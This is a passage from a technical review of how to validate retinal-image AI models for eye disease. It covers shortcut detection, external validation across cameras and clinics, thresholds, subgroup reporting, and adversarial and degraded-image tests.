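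Ilanchezian and colleagues propose using the method to look for shortcuts, but they did not test it for that purpose. The diffusion model tends to produce changes that look natural, so it may suppress an odd artefact that the classifier relies on. The study steered the diffusion model with both the ordinary classifier and a second one trained to resist small deliberate changes to images, and the second classifier may rely on different features. The training data also contained few eyes with severe disease, and the method generally failed to generate laser scars, so it could not show whether a classifier uses them. One way to test the method would be to add a small mark to the diseased training photographs, train a classifier that depends on the mark, and check whether the counterfactuals reveal it.

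Age is harder to audit this way because the forecast should change somewhat with age. The model in *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* can show how the retina in an OCT scan might look at a different age. Suppose a validator used it to make an eye look ten years older without adding any signs of AMD, then gave both versions to an AMD progression model. Dong and colleagues estimate that the rate of progression rises 7% per year of age, which compounds to roughly double over ten years (1.07¹⁰). A doubled forecast would therefore be reasonable, but a fivefold increase would suggest that the progression model relies too heavily on age. No published study appears to have tried this.

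### What saliency maps can and cannot locate

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. One common method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, called SHAP, divides the image into patches, hides them in many combinations, and estimates how much each patch contributes to the score. If the map highlights a camera logo, that is evidence that the model relies on a shortcut. Making the map requires no new training data and no list of suspected attributes. But the map shows only where the influential pixels are, so it can't distinguish between features that occupy the same place.

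For example, Sourget and colleagues applied SHAP to a Chákṣu photograph, and the map highlighted the optic disc. A network could produce much the same map whether it had learned the sign of glaucoma, which is a cup that is large relative to the disc, or only the size of the disc, because both measurements use the same pixels. The experiment with enlarged masks gives reason to suspect that the network relies on disc size, but the map cannot confirm this or rule it out. The map also highlighted the edges of the photograph, where the three cameras differ in their cropping and printed text.

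Hemelings and colleagues averaged their maps over 2,643 test photographs to find consistent patterns. When they hid the disc, the maps highlighted areas above and below it, towards the macula, where the nerve-fibre layer is thickest. They took this as support for their view that the network detects damage to the layer. But the retina's largest blood vessels run through the same areas. When Müller and colleagues changed the apparent age of an eye to that of an older person, the bright sheen around the thickest vessels tended to fade, as it does in real ageing. A network that estimated age from this sheen could therefore produce a similar map.

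Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. A camera may add a slight tint or noise pattern to every pixel, and a map of this influence might be faint everywhere or follow the outlines of the eye. SHAP also explains one image at a time, so an influence common to all images is easy to overlook.

To find out which feature in a highlighted area matters, the validator has to change each candidate feature separately. For the optic disc, that means enlarging the disc and cup together, keeping their ratio the same, and then enlarging the cup alone. A network that relies on disc size would respond to the first change, while one that relies on the cup-to-disc ratio, a sign of glaucoma, would respond mainly to the second.

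## Testing on new cameras, clinics and populations

The tests for shortcuts work only if someone suspects the right attribute and that attribute varies in the available data. External validation doesn't require knowing which attribute to suspect, because it checks only whether the finished model still works on patients from another source. It is uncommon for progression models, and developers had externally validated only seven of the 20 AMD models in Aljied and colleagues' review. Most of the evidence on cameras, foundation models and thresholds comes from studies of models that detect disease rather than forecast it.

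### Four forms of external validation

An external test can use later patients, other places, other devices or other populations. Each form changes some conditions and leaves others untested.

| Test | What usually changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same clinics | Treatments, referral rules, staff | Cameras, local population |
| Other places | Referral routes, graders, visit schedules | Make of device, ethnicity |
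| Other devices | Colour, sharpness, field of view | Patients, graders |
| Other populations | Age, ethnicity, severity of disease | Device, grading scale |

The invented rule that predicts progression whenever camera A took the photograph would do as well as before on next year's patients at the same hospital, because the specialist clinic would still own camera A. It would fail at a clinic that owns only camera A, where it would predict progression for every patient. A model that mostly estimates the patient's age might pass a test on a new camera but rank patients poorly at a clinic where nearly everyone is about 80.

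Real external tests usually change several conditions at once, so for each external dataset the validator should record which of the four differed from the development data.

### A change of camera

*From Canon to Nikon* (October 2026) comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the camera, because all its photographs come from three outpatient centres in São Paulo. A Canon camera took about 65% of them and a Nikon the rest. A frozen network, RETFound-Green (a smaller successor to RETFound), converted each photograph into an embedding. The study trained five types of simple classifier on the Canon embeddings at four image resolutions. For each of 12 tasks, it chose the classifier and resolution that performed best on Canon validation images, then tested that pair on new Canon patients and on the Nikon photographs. The table shows results for six of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.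 The figures are AUCs except in the last row, which gives agreement with the graders on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting DR | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Detecting macular oedema | 0.952 (0.928–0.975) | 0.952 (0.931–0.965) |
| Detecting AMD | 0.976 (0.961–0.987) | 0.909 (0.857–0.948) |
| Detecting hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 (0.809–0.909) | 0.690 (0.635–0.745) |
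| Detecting haemorrhage | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |
| Grading DR from 0 to 4 | 0.692 (0.615–0.765) | 0.527 (0.478–0.577) |

On the Nikon photographs, the model detected diabetic retinopathy as well as it did on the Canon ones, but it was much worse at grading the disease. Validators therefore can't assume that a model's other outputs will transfer just because one did.

The fall for haemorrhage is probably real, even though the two intervals overlap, because the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Estimating each standard error from the width of its interval and combining the two gives a fall of 0.235, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.41, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.

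*From Canon to Nikon* concludes that the choice of classifier matters less than the camera, but its results for grading DR don't support this. The classifier with the best Canon validation result fell from 0.692 to 0.527 on Nikon photographs, while a support vector machine at the same resolution rose from 0.635 to 0.705. The difference between the two on Nikon photographs was 0.178, slightly more than the first classifier lost when the camera changed. Choosing between them by Canon results alone would therefore have favoured the one that did worse on Nikon photographs.

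The cause of the falls is also unclear. Specialists judged 18.6% of the Nikon photographs inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones. Most of the gap came from photographs that did not show the required area of retina (15.8% against 4.8%). Focus was slightly better on the Nikon. By a rough calculation, the extra inadequate photographs would lower the AUC for haemorrhage from 0.804 to about 0.74, well above the observed 0.569. This assumes that any comparison involving an inadequate photograph is no better than a coin toss, and that inadequate photographs are equally common in eyes with and without haemorrhages.

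Recorded image quality is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The camera's optics and processing or differences between the patients could also contribute, but the data cannot separate these effects. Repeating the test on only the photographs of adequate quality would help identify the cause, though photographing the same eyes with both cameras would help more.

A model that performs differently across cameras can also perform differently across populations. According to *From Canon to Nikon*, a refurbished Canon costs more than twice as much as a refurbished Nikon in Brazil. If poorer clinics buy the cheaper camera, most of the errors it causes will affect their patients.

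### What retinal foundation models have shown

RETFound's developers presented it in 2023 as a foundation model for generalisable disease detection. *ORDER-DR* (Sheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes RETFound as showing that pretraining on unlabelled retinal images can improve generalisable detection. A natural test is to compare such a model with one pretrained on everyday photographs.

Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, compared general and retinal image encoders as part of a benchmark of 532 configurations, each a combination of model, dataset, task and method. The benchmark used ten public datasets and three tasks: detecting any DR, referable DR and signs of glaucoma. They tested the encoders by linear probing, which freezes the network and fits a logistic regression to its embeddings. Three general encoders had a mean AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.667 for seven retinal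 ones. The gap was largest on the only dataset of mobile-phone photographs (0.754 against 0.592), but that dataset also differed from the others in its patients and labels.

The average for the retinal encoders is misleading. Six of the seven are versions of RETFound, and two of those scored exactly chance (0.50) on every dataset, including one on which the seventh, VisionFM, scored 1.00. This looks more like a technical failure than a lack of information in the embeddings. Without those two versions, the retinal mean rises to about 0.73. VisionFM had the highest average of all ten encoders, so the results are evidence against RETFound in this test more than against retinal pretraining in general.

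The logistic regression settings may have contributed. Restrepo and colleagues used the same penalty on large weights for every encoder without rescaling the embeddings first. If one encoder's outputs are a tenth the size of another's, its classifier needs weights ten times as large to give the same predictions, and a penalty on the squared weights becomes a hundred times as large. An encoder can then perform badly because its outputs are small, even if they contain the necessary information. Refitting the classifiers on resampled training data changed each encoder's mean AUC by at most 0.012, but every refit used the same penalty, so this check could not reveal the problem.

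For linear probing in *FOCUS*, Restrepo and colleagues trained a new classifier on each dataset and tested it on other images from that dataset, so they did not test transfer to a new source as *From Canon to Nikon* does. They did test transfer for six language models that accept images, fine-tuning each model on one of two Brazilian datasets and testing it on the other datasets. There, fine-tuning raised the mean AUC by only 0.002, though it slightly improved accuracy and calibration.

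*FOCUS* did not retrain all the weights of any image encoder, so its results with frozen features don't show how well RETFound would do if a developer fully retrained it for a task. Frozen features can also work well, as when frozen RETFound-Green detected DR with an AUC of 0.940 on the Canon photographs, which belong to one of the ten *FOCUS* datasets. The RETFound versions that worked had average AUCs of 0.63 to 0.69 on that dataset, although those averages include referable DR and glaucoma. None of these tests involved forecasting, so a developer who builds a progression model on a foundation model still has to show that the forecasts transfer.

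### Fundus-based AMD age in a second trial

Dong and colleagues' network estimates a patient's age from a fundus photograph. They call this estimate "fundus-based AMD age", and it tends to be higher in eyes with more severe AMD. They tested their survival model with this measure and with the patient's actual age, first in AREDS and then, without refitting, in AREDS2, a second American trial.

| C-index (95% confidence interval) | AREDS, held-out participants | AREDS2 |
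|---|---|---|
| With actual age | 0.836 (0.788–0.880) | 0.715 (0.699–0.730) |
| With fundus-based AMD age | 0.888 (0.853–0.919) | 0.756 (0.742–0.770) |

The image model's fall of 0.13 in C-index does not by itself show a failure to transfer, because the model with actual age fell almost as much, by 0.12, and had no network that a change in the photographs could affect. Most of the image measure's advantage remained, at 0.041 in AREDS2 compared with 0.052 in AREDS. Dong and colleagues also replaced the graded signs of AMD in both models with simpler ones that eye specialists had recorded. The C-index of the image model then fell by more, from 0.857 to 0.698, but its advantage grew slightly, from 0.049 to 0.060.

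Among test eyes without late AMD at the start, those in the AREDS2 trial generally had more advanced disease than those in the AREDS trial. In AREDS, 42% had no AMD, 42% had early AMD and 16% had intermediate AMD, compared with 1%, 20% and 79% in AREDS2. AREDS2 therefore had few of the easy pairs that match a healthy eye with one that has intermediate AMD.

### How a narrower range of risk lowers the C-index

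An invented example shows the size of this case-mix effect. A model sorts patients into three groups and correctly predicts each group's risk of progressing within five years. Two clinics see different proportions of these groups.

| Group | Predicted and true risk | Patients at clinic 1 | Progress | Patients at clinic 2 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 400 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 10% | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
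| Severe | 50% | 200 | 100 | 800 | 400 |
| **AUC** | | **0.83** | | **0.63** | |

The AUC falls by 0.20, although every predicted risk is correct at both clinics. At clinic 2, most pairs consist of two patients from the severe group, whom the model cannot tell apart. Adding many healthy eyes to a test set raises the AUC and can hide a fault in the model.

A validator can check whether case mix explains a fall by calculating the AUC to expect if the predicted risks were correct. With *p* as a patient's predicted risk, and summing over all pairs of different patients *i* and *j*:

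Expected AUC = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) *r*ᵢⱼ / Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ)

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if patient *i* has the higher predicted risk, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. At clinic 2 the formula gives 0.63. An observed AUC near 0.63 would mean that the mix of patients explains the fall, while 0.55 would suggest a fault in the model or its inputs. The formula assumes that the predicted risks are correct, so the validator should also check calibration within each group. If the model is sound, about 10% of moderate patients and 50% of severe patients will progress at both clinics.

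Another method reweights the development test patients to match the new clinic. Clinic 2 has half of clinic 1's share of moderate patients, four times its share of severe patients and no mild patients, so the weights are 0.5, 4 and 0. The reweighted AUC from clinic 1 is again 0.63. Unlike the formula, this method uses observed outcomes, but it needs enough test patients in every group present at the new clinic. To match AREDS2, the 131 AREDS test eyes with intermediate AMD would get 79% of the weight, so the estimate would be imprecise.

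Case mix is the most likely main cause of the fall in performance of Dong and colleagues' model, because the comparison model showed a parallel fall. AREDS2 also used coarser scales for some signs of AMD, and its participants were about five years older on average, which could also have contributed. The result provides little evidence of how the model performs in people who aren't White, because 97% of the AREDS2 participants were White. Only 50 were Black and 30 were Asian, too few for a useful C-index in either group.

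### From the HARBOR trial to a Miami clinic

Case mix is harder to separate from other causes in a test of OCT forecasts. *Prediction of age-related macular degeneration disease using a sequential deep learning approach* (Banerjee, de Sisternes and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that forecasts wet AMD from a patient's series of visits. Software measures the size, number and reflectivity of drusen on the scan from each visit. A recurrent network, which processes the visits in order, combines these measurements with age, sex, race, smoking and visual acuity.

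The developers trained the model on 671 eyes from the HARBOR trial, in which every patient already had wet AMD in the other eye. They then tested it on 719 eyes from ordinary practice at an eye institute in Miami.

| Forecast period | AUC in HARBOR, cross-validation | AUC in Miami |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 6 months | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 21 months | 0.97 | 0.68 |

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the fall in AUC at 21 months mainly to differences between the patients. Most of those in Miami had not had wet AMD in either eye, which lowers their risk. Progression occurred within 21 months of 60% of visits in HARBOR and 21% in Miami. Testing on a different kind of patient can lower an AUC, though a difference in how often progression occurs does not do so by itself. When the developers kept only Miami patients whose other eye already had wet AMD, the AUC rose above 0.9, but they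 considered the remaining cases too few to be reliable.

The way visits were labelled suggests another explanation. HARBOR lasted 24 months, so a visit could count as stable for 21 months only if it took place in the first three. An eye that progressed could contribute visits from any month before progression. This explains how 60% of visits could be positive when only 22% of eyes progressed. A patient with a long series of earlier visits was therefore almost certain to progress, and a network that reads the whole series could use its length as a shortcut. The link between length and progression would be weaker in Miami, where patients came about every ten months and many had longer follow-up.

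The number of visits cannot account for the whole difference in performance between HARBOR and Miami, though it may have inflated the AUC of 0.97. The developers also tested the model on only the first five visits of each eye, so the length of the series gave it no information. At 18 months, its sensitivity and specificity were still 0.88 and 0.87 in HARBOR, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 in Miami.

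The Miami test used a new place and population, but both sites had Cirrus OCT scanners. The developers also excluded Miami scans with a weak signal. Even the good three-month result therefore does not show how the model would perform on another make of scanner or on poor-quality scans.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

The share of flagged patients who have the disease or will progress, called the positive predictive value, falls as the outcome becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

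Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to 1,000 patients and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases that the model flags | 270 | 45 |
| Negative cases that it flags | 70 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 32% |
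| Share of unflagged patients who are negative | 95% | 99% |

To bring the positive predictive value back to 79% at a prevalence of 5%, specificity would have to rise from 90% to 98.8%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays at 90%, but it may not, because patients in screening programmes tend to have milder disease, which is harder to detect. A validator should therefore measure sensitivity in the intended setting. The predictive value should also be calculated from the prevalence in that setting, because public test sets often contain far more disease than a screening programme would find.

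### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold can fail in a new setting even when the model still separates diseased from healthy eyes. For example, a new camera may lower every score, so that some diseased eyes fall below the threshold.

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, report an extreme case of failure on external images. They trained a network to classify photographs as cataract, DR, glaucoma or normal. It correctly classified all 165 DR images in the internal test. In an initial run on external data, it identified none of the 457 DR images, and the highest DR probability it gave any of them was 0.17. After the researchers corrected the colour of the external images, sensitivity for DR rose to 39.6%. The AUC for DR was then 0.988, which suggests that a lower threshold would have detected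 many more cases.

That AUC may overstate how well the network detects DR, because all the external DR images came from one dataset, Messidor-2, and all the others from another, ODIR-5K. A network that could only tell the datasets apart would also have ranked the DR images well. The zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's later figures. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy report an accuracy of 87.3% on the uncorrected images. To reach that with every DR image wrong, the network would have needed to classify 98.8% of the other images correctly, compared with about 94% after the colour correction. The zero probably comes from a run with different settings, so it illustrates the danger but is not a reliable measure of it.

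*ORDER-DR* is a better-documented case. It trained a DR model on the public APTOS dataset, chose a threshold on APTOS validation images, and applied that threshold unchanged to 1,744 images from Messidor-2.

| Referable DR | APTOS test | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| Sensitivity | 0.946 | 0.415 |
| Specificity | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Calibration error | 0.049 | 0.160 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency across ten bands of risk. On average, the model missed 267 of the 457 Messidor-2 images with referable DR, which a clinic could not have known from the AUC of 0.861 alone.

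Sheng and colleagues suggest that a threshold suited to the new setting would make the model more sensitive. They also tried a much lower threshold, chosen to give at least 99% sensitivity on the APTOS validation images. On Messidor-2, this threshold gave a sensitivity of 0.679 and a specificity of 0.872. The model therefore still missed about a third of the cases, while raising more false alarms than it had on APTOS at the original threshold. The scores had shifted, but the model had also become worse at ranking the images, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

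A validation report should give sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the developer fixed in advance. If the validator also tries a local threshold, those results should go in a separate column, and the patients used to choose it should not be in the test set. Plotting the scores of positive and negative cases at each site helps to distinguish a threshold that doesn't suit the site, where both groups' scores have shifted by the same amount, from a model that ranks patients less accurately, where the two groups overlap more than before.

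### Reporting results by camera, clinic and subgroup

A study of a progression model should report results separately for each camera, clinic, baseline grade, age band, sex and ethnic group. For each group, it should give the number of patients, the number who progressed, the C-index, sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold, and the ratio of observed to expected cases. It should also include a table showing which cameras each clinic used, because if every clinic has its own camera, the results can't show whether the camera or the clinic caused a difference.

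Every estimate needs a confidence interval because many subgroups are small. The table shows the 95% interval around a sensitivity of 90%, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Progressors in the subgroup | Flagged by the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

A subgroup with only ten patients whose disease progressed is too small to show whether the model is excellent or poor. Researchers should report that uncertainty rather than conclude that the model works equally well in the subgroup.

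The interval should reflect chance differences between patients. *ORDER-DR* reports a sensitivity of 0.415 ± 0.026 on Messidor-2, but that range comes from training the model three times with different random starts. It shows how stable the training was and would not shrink if the test set were larger. Dong and colleagues instead bootstrapped participants, using the same resamples for both models they compared. This gives a valid interval for the difference between the models as well as for each C-index.

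Restrepo and colleagues found that models with a higher AUC tended to have larger gaps in sensitivity between age groups or between the sexes, so choosing a model by AUC alone could widen these gaps. They report each gap as an absolute difference, so chance can produce a gap even when the model is equally sensitive in both groups. For example, if its true sensitivity is 90% in two groups with 50 positive cases each, the measured gap will average about five percentage points. A confidence interval for the signed difference shows whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Among many subgroup comparisons, a few will show differences by chance alone, so validators should specify the most important comparisons before seeing the results.

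Each row should also state how many images the validator or the software rejected. The Miami test excluded weak scans, and the Messidor-2 test used only images that graders had judged good enough to grade. If a clinic's cheaper camera produces twice as many unusable photographs as another camera, a model can appear equally accurate on both while producing no result for far more of that clinic's patients.

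## Testing with adversarial and degraded images

An external dataset shows how a model copes with the cameras and patients in that dataset, but a clinic may later produce images unlike any of them. A validator can explore other conditions by altering images, or by retraining the model and comparing the copies. These tests address three separate questions:

- Could someone deliberately alter a photograph so that the model gets it wrong?
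- Do ordinary faults such as blur or poor lighting affect the model?
- Would another model, trained the same way and equally accurate on ordinary tests, respond differently to new conditions?

Answering one question does not answer the others. Almost all the experiments below used models that detect disease, so any conclusions drawn from them about models that predict progression are inferences.

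### How an adversarial test works

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model errs. To look for one, a tester first sets a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may move. The tester then searches within that limit for the altered image *x*′ that gives the largest loss *L* for the true label *y*:

maximise *L*(*x*′, *y*), with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

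There are far too many possible images to try them all, so the search follows the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(gradient)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit. It usually finds a more damaging image than FGSM, but it can still miss the worst one, so a failed attack does not prove that a model is secure.

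A simple invented model shows why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, here scaled from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get the log-odds of disease. An attacker could change every value by 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the log-odds. The log-odds would then rise by 150,528 × 0.01/255 = 5.9, enough to raise the predicted probability of disease from 10% to 98%. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the log-odds would typically move by only √150,528 × 0.01/255 = 0.015.

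A tester with full access to the model can use its gradients to alter images, which is called a white-box attack. A tester without access can train a substitute model, attack that, and send the altered images to the real model to see whether it makes the same mistakes, which is one kind of black-box attack. A validator with the developer's cooperation can use the white-box attack to look for the worst case and the black-box attack to approximate what an outsider could do. For a progression model, the worst case could be the largest rise or fall in a patient's predicted two-year risk.

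### Attacks on models that detect diabetic retinopathy

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained a network to detect referable DR on a large public set of fundus photographs. Its AUC was 0.910 on unaltered test images and 0.000 under a white-box PGD attack. An AUC of zero means that every healthy eye scored higher than every diseased one, because the attack raised the scores of healthy eyes and lowered those of diseased eyes. A black-box attack, which used a separately trained substitute of the same design, reduced the AUC to 0.002. The researchers could not see the changes in the images.

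A visible patch that works on any photograph also reduced the AUC to 0.000. A patch cut from a real fundus photograph reduced it only to 0.828, so covering part of the retina could not explain the failure.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) measured how small a change could fool a model. With changes limited to 1/255, their DR detector's accuracy fell from 91% to 1% under FGSM and to zero under PGD. They concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which often need a limit above 8/255. The comparison is uneven because the figure for everyday photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer out of many, whereas any error counted in their own tests.

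Ma and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could use the network's internal features to distinguish altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.98. However, these attacks were not designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knows about a detector can often design an attack that evades it.

An outsider's success depends heavily on how closely the substitute model resembles the target model. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) varied this resemblance in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, using 88,702 fundus photographs. They limited changes to the images to 1% of the brightness range, which they found almost invisible. The table shows the AUC for referable DR, averaged over two network designs and two attack methods. "Pretrained" means the network first learned to classify everyday photographs.

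| Target and substitute | AUC before attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Neither pretrained, same design | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Neither pretrained, same design, different training patients | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Neither pretrained, different designs, different training patients and half as many images | 0.86 | 0.80 |

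Pretraining made the model more accurate but also easier to attack through a similar substitute model. Bortsova and colleagues suggest avoiding pretraining in security-critical systems if performance does not suffer much. With little training data, however, performance suffers severely. When they trained on about 3,900 images, the model without pretraining had an AUC of only 0.61 before the attack, which barely changed it. The pretrained model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13.

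Retinal foundation models may make attacks that transfer between models more common, because many developers start from the same weights. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), researchers used one foundation model to build a single perturbation and added it to new microscope images of tissue. Accuracy fell for that model and for six others whose weights they had not used. Direct testing would be needed to show whether retinal models such as RETFound share this weakness.

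Newer designs are still vulnerable to adversarial images. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested four compact networks on several sets of small medical images, including OCT scans. Every network performed much worse under FGSM and PGD attacks. Design choices that seemed to help with realistic image faults did not protect against these attacks.

### Who could attack a clinic's model, and why

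Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, point to money as the main motive for attacking medical models in the United States, where doctors and insurers already dispute which procedures insurance should cover. In the 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms DR. The insurer could add noise to photographs of mild cases so that fewer patients qualify. An ophthalmologist with the opposite incentive could stick a patch on the camera lens so that every patient tests positive.

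A progression model could create similar incentives if its forecast determined who received preventive treatment or extra appointments. A company running a drug trial might also benefit from altering the photographs taken after treatment if a model's reading of the retina served as the trial's outcome.

These cases are hypothetical. Nobody had found such an attack in health care when Finlayson and colleagues wrote in March 2019, and later that year *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present". A user who sees the model's score could also manipulate the outcome without any knowledge of gradients, by taking several photographs and submitting only the one with the preferred result.

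Bortsova and colleagues recommend protective measures when users have a motive to manipulate the output and could change the input without anyone noticing. Finlayson and colleagues propose one such measure, which is to store a hash of each photograph when the camera takes it and compare it with the hash of the image that reaches the model. A mismatch shows that someone changed the file, but this check would not detect a patch on the lens or a user who chose among several genuine photographs.

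Bortsova and colleagues also advise developers not to publish a system's design or the details of its training data. But the checks for leakage and shortcuts depend on those details. If developers gave them to a validator in confidence, the checks would still be possible and outsiders would get no help in building a close substitute, though other researchers would be unable to repeat the work.

### What worst-case noise says about reliability and shortcuts

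Finlayson and colleagues stress in their 2019 article that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident. A model's failure under attack therefore does not show that it is unreliable in ordinary use.

Bortsova and colleagues' control experiment supports this. They shuffled the noise from each attack so that the same changes fell on randomly chosen pixels. FGSM noise lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, but shuffled FGSM noise lowered it only to 0.85. This matches the invented linear model, in which random changes cancel out. However, the experiment doesn't show that the tested model can cope with everyday faults, because a blurred lens or a yellow tint changes neighbouring pixels together and the effects need not cancel. At three times the noise limit, even shuffled FGSM noise reduced the AUC to 0.73.

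Some researchers think adversarial weakness and reliance on shortcuts have a common cause. They argue that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people cannot see. A model that relies on such textures will fail when an attacker or a new camera alters them.

Ma and colleagues' results fit this account only in part. Their saliency maps for some medical images highlighted large areas of texture that were not necessarily related to the diagnosis, and attacks shifted the highlighted areas away from the lesions. But they favor the explanation that the networks were too large for a simple task, which made the loss rise steeply around each image. They used the same large network for every medical dataset, so they did not test whether a smaller one would resist attack better.

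The two weaknesses can also occur separately. A model might predict progression whenever a photograph's average red value exceeds a threshold, because camera A gives a redder picture than camera B. An attack that changes every pixel by one brightness level moves that average by at most one level. If the two cameras differ by 20 levels and the threshold lies halfway between them, the attack fails on typical photographs, even though the model relies entirely on a shortcut. A model that responds only to real signs of disease could still be easy to fool if it adds up small contributions from many pixels.

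Testing a model's resistance to adversarial images therefore cannot replace the masking and stratified tests for shortcuts. The common-cause argument could be tested directly by training the same network on data with and without a link between camera and outcome, then comparing the smallest image change that makes each version predict incorrectly.

### Blur, uneven light and other ordinary faults

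A degradation test applies a known fault to good photographs at increasing strengths and measures how the model's performance changes. Because the patients and labels stay the same, any change comes from the fault. The strengths below are examples, and a validator should choose a range that covers the faults in photographs from the intended clinics.

| Fault | Way to simulate it | Example strengths |
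|---|---|---|
| Blur | Average each pixel with its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve | Bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4 pixels |
| Uneven light | Darken the image gradually towards one side | 20%, 40% or 60% darker at the edge |
| Cropping | Remove the outer part of the image | 5%, 10% or 20% of the width |
| Compression | Save the image as a JPEG file | Quality setting of 90, 50 or 20 |
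| Colour cast | Multiply the red values | By 1.05, 1.1 or 1.2 |

Testers should add image faults to the original photograph, before the model's software crops, resizes or recolours it, because those steps may remove a fault or make it worse.

Blur affects small lesions most. *Novel quantitative indicators of digital ophthalmoscopy image quality* (2019) shows a blurred fundus photograph in which the fine vessels have lost their contrast. It adds that focus is a particular problem with smartphones, whose automatic settings were not designed for the retina. If a lesion's darkness follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the blur has standard deviation σ, the share of the lesion's peak contrast that remains is:

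*s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

With a blur of 3 pixels, a tiny lesion (*s* = 1.5) keeps 20% of its contrast and a large haemorrhage (*s* = 10) keeps 92%. A DR model should therefore lose accuracy on mild disease before it does on severe disease. As in a masking test, a model that stays just as accurate on mild disease after the small lesions have disappeared could be using a shortcut.

The same image fault can affect accuracy and calibration differently. In the invented example below, three equally large groups of patients have true risks of progression of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the model predicts these risks correctly from good photographs. A mild colour cast adds 0.4 to every patient's predicted log-odds, and a strong one adds 0.8.

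| Colour cast | Predicted risks | AUC | Observed/expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, 10%, 20% | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Mild | 7%, 14%, 27% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Strong | 10%, 20%, 36% | 0.66 | 0.53 |

A strong colour cast on every photograph nearly doubles the expected number of cases but doesn't change the order of the patients, and so doesn't change the AUC. If only half the photographs in each group have the strong cast, the AUC falls too, but only to 0.65. The report should therefore give calibration, and sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold, for every fault at every strength. For a model that compares several visits, the validator should also degrade the photographs from one visit at a time, since a single blurred photograph could look like a change in the eye.

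A model can be robust to changes in image quality and still detect disease poorly. For example, one that gave every photograph the same score would be perfectly robust. In the benchmark by Restrepo and colleagues, general-purpose language models that accept images had a perfect average score of 1.000 for robustness to image quality in glaucoma detection, but their average AUC was only 0.630.

*Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) tested changes to the retina's general appearance instead of simulated faults. It found that RETFound was sensitive to broad changes in colour, contrast and brightness outside the blood vessels. Painting over the lesions that software had detected there made little difference. The model may have relied more on the photograph's overall look than on lesions. But the software may have missed some lesions, and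 the broad changes may have removed real signs of disease along with the effects of lighting and camera.

It is uncertain how well simulated faults predict the effect of real ones. Real faults often occur together, and they are more common in some patients than in others. For example, blur and AMD are both more common in older patients, but artificial blur applied to everyone's photographs lacks that link. Comparing good and poor real photographs from different patients preserves the link, but it mixes the effect of the fault with differences between the patients.

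Repeat photographs could help to show whether simulated blur affects a model's scores in the same way as real blur. When a photographer retakes a blurred picture, the clinic may have a blurred and a sharp image of the same eye from the same visit. A validator could blur the sharp image to match the other, then compare the model's scores for the two. Close agreement across many pairs would support using the simulation. The comparison should include photographs that the clinic would normally reject, unless the model's software will also reject them.

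### When identically trained models disagree

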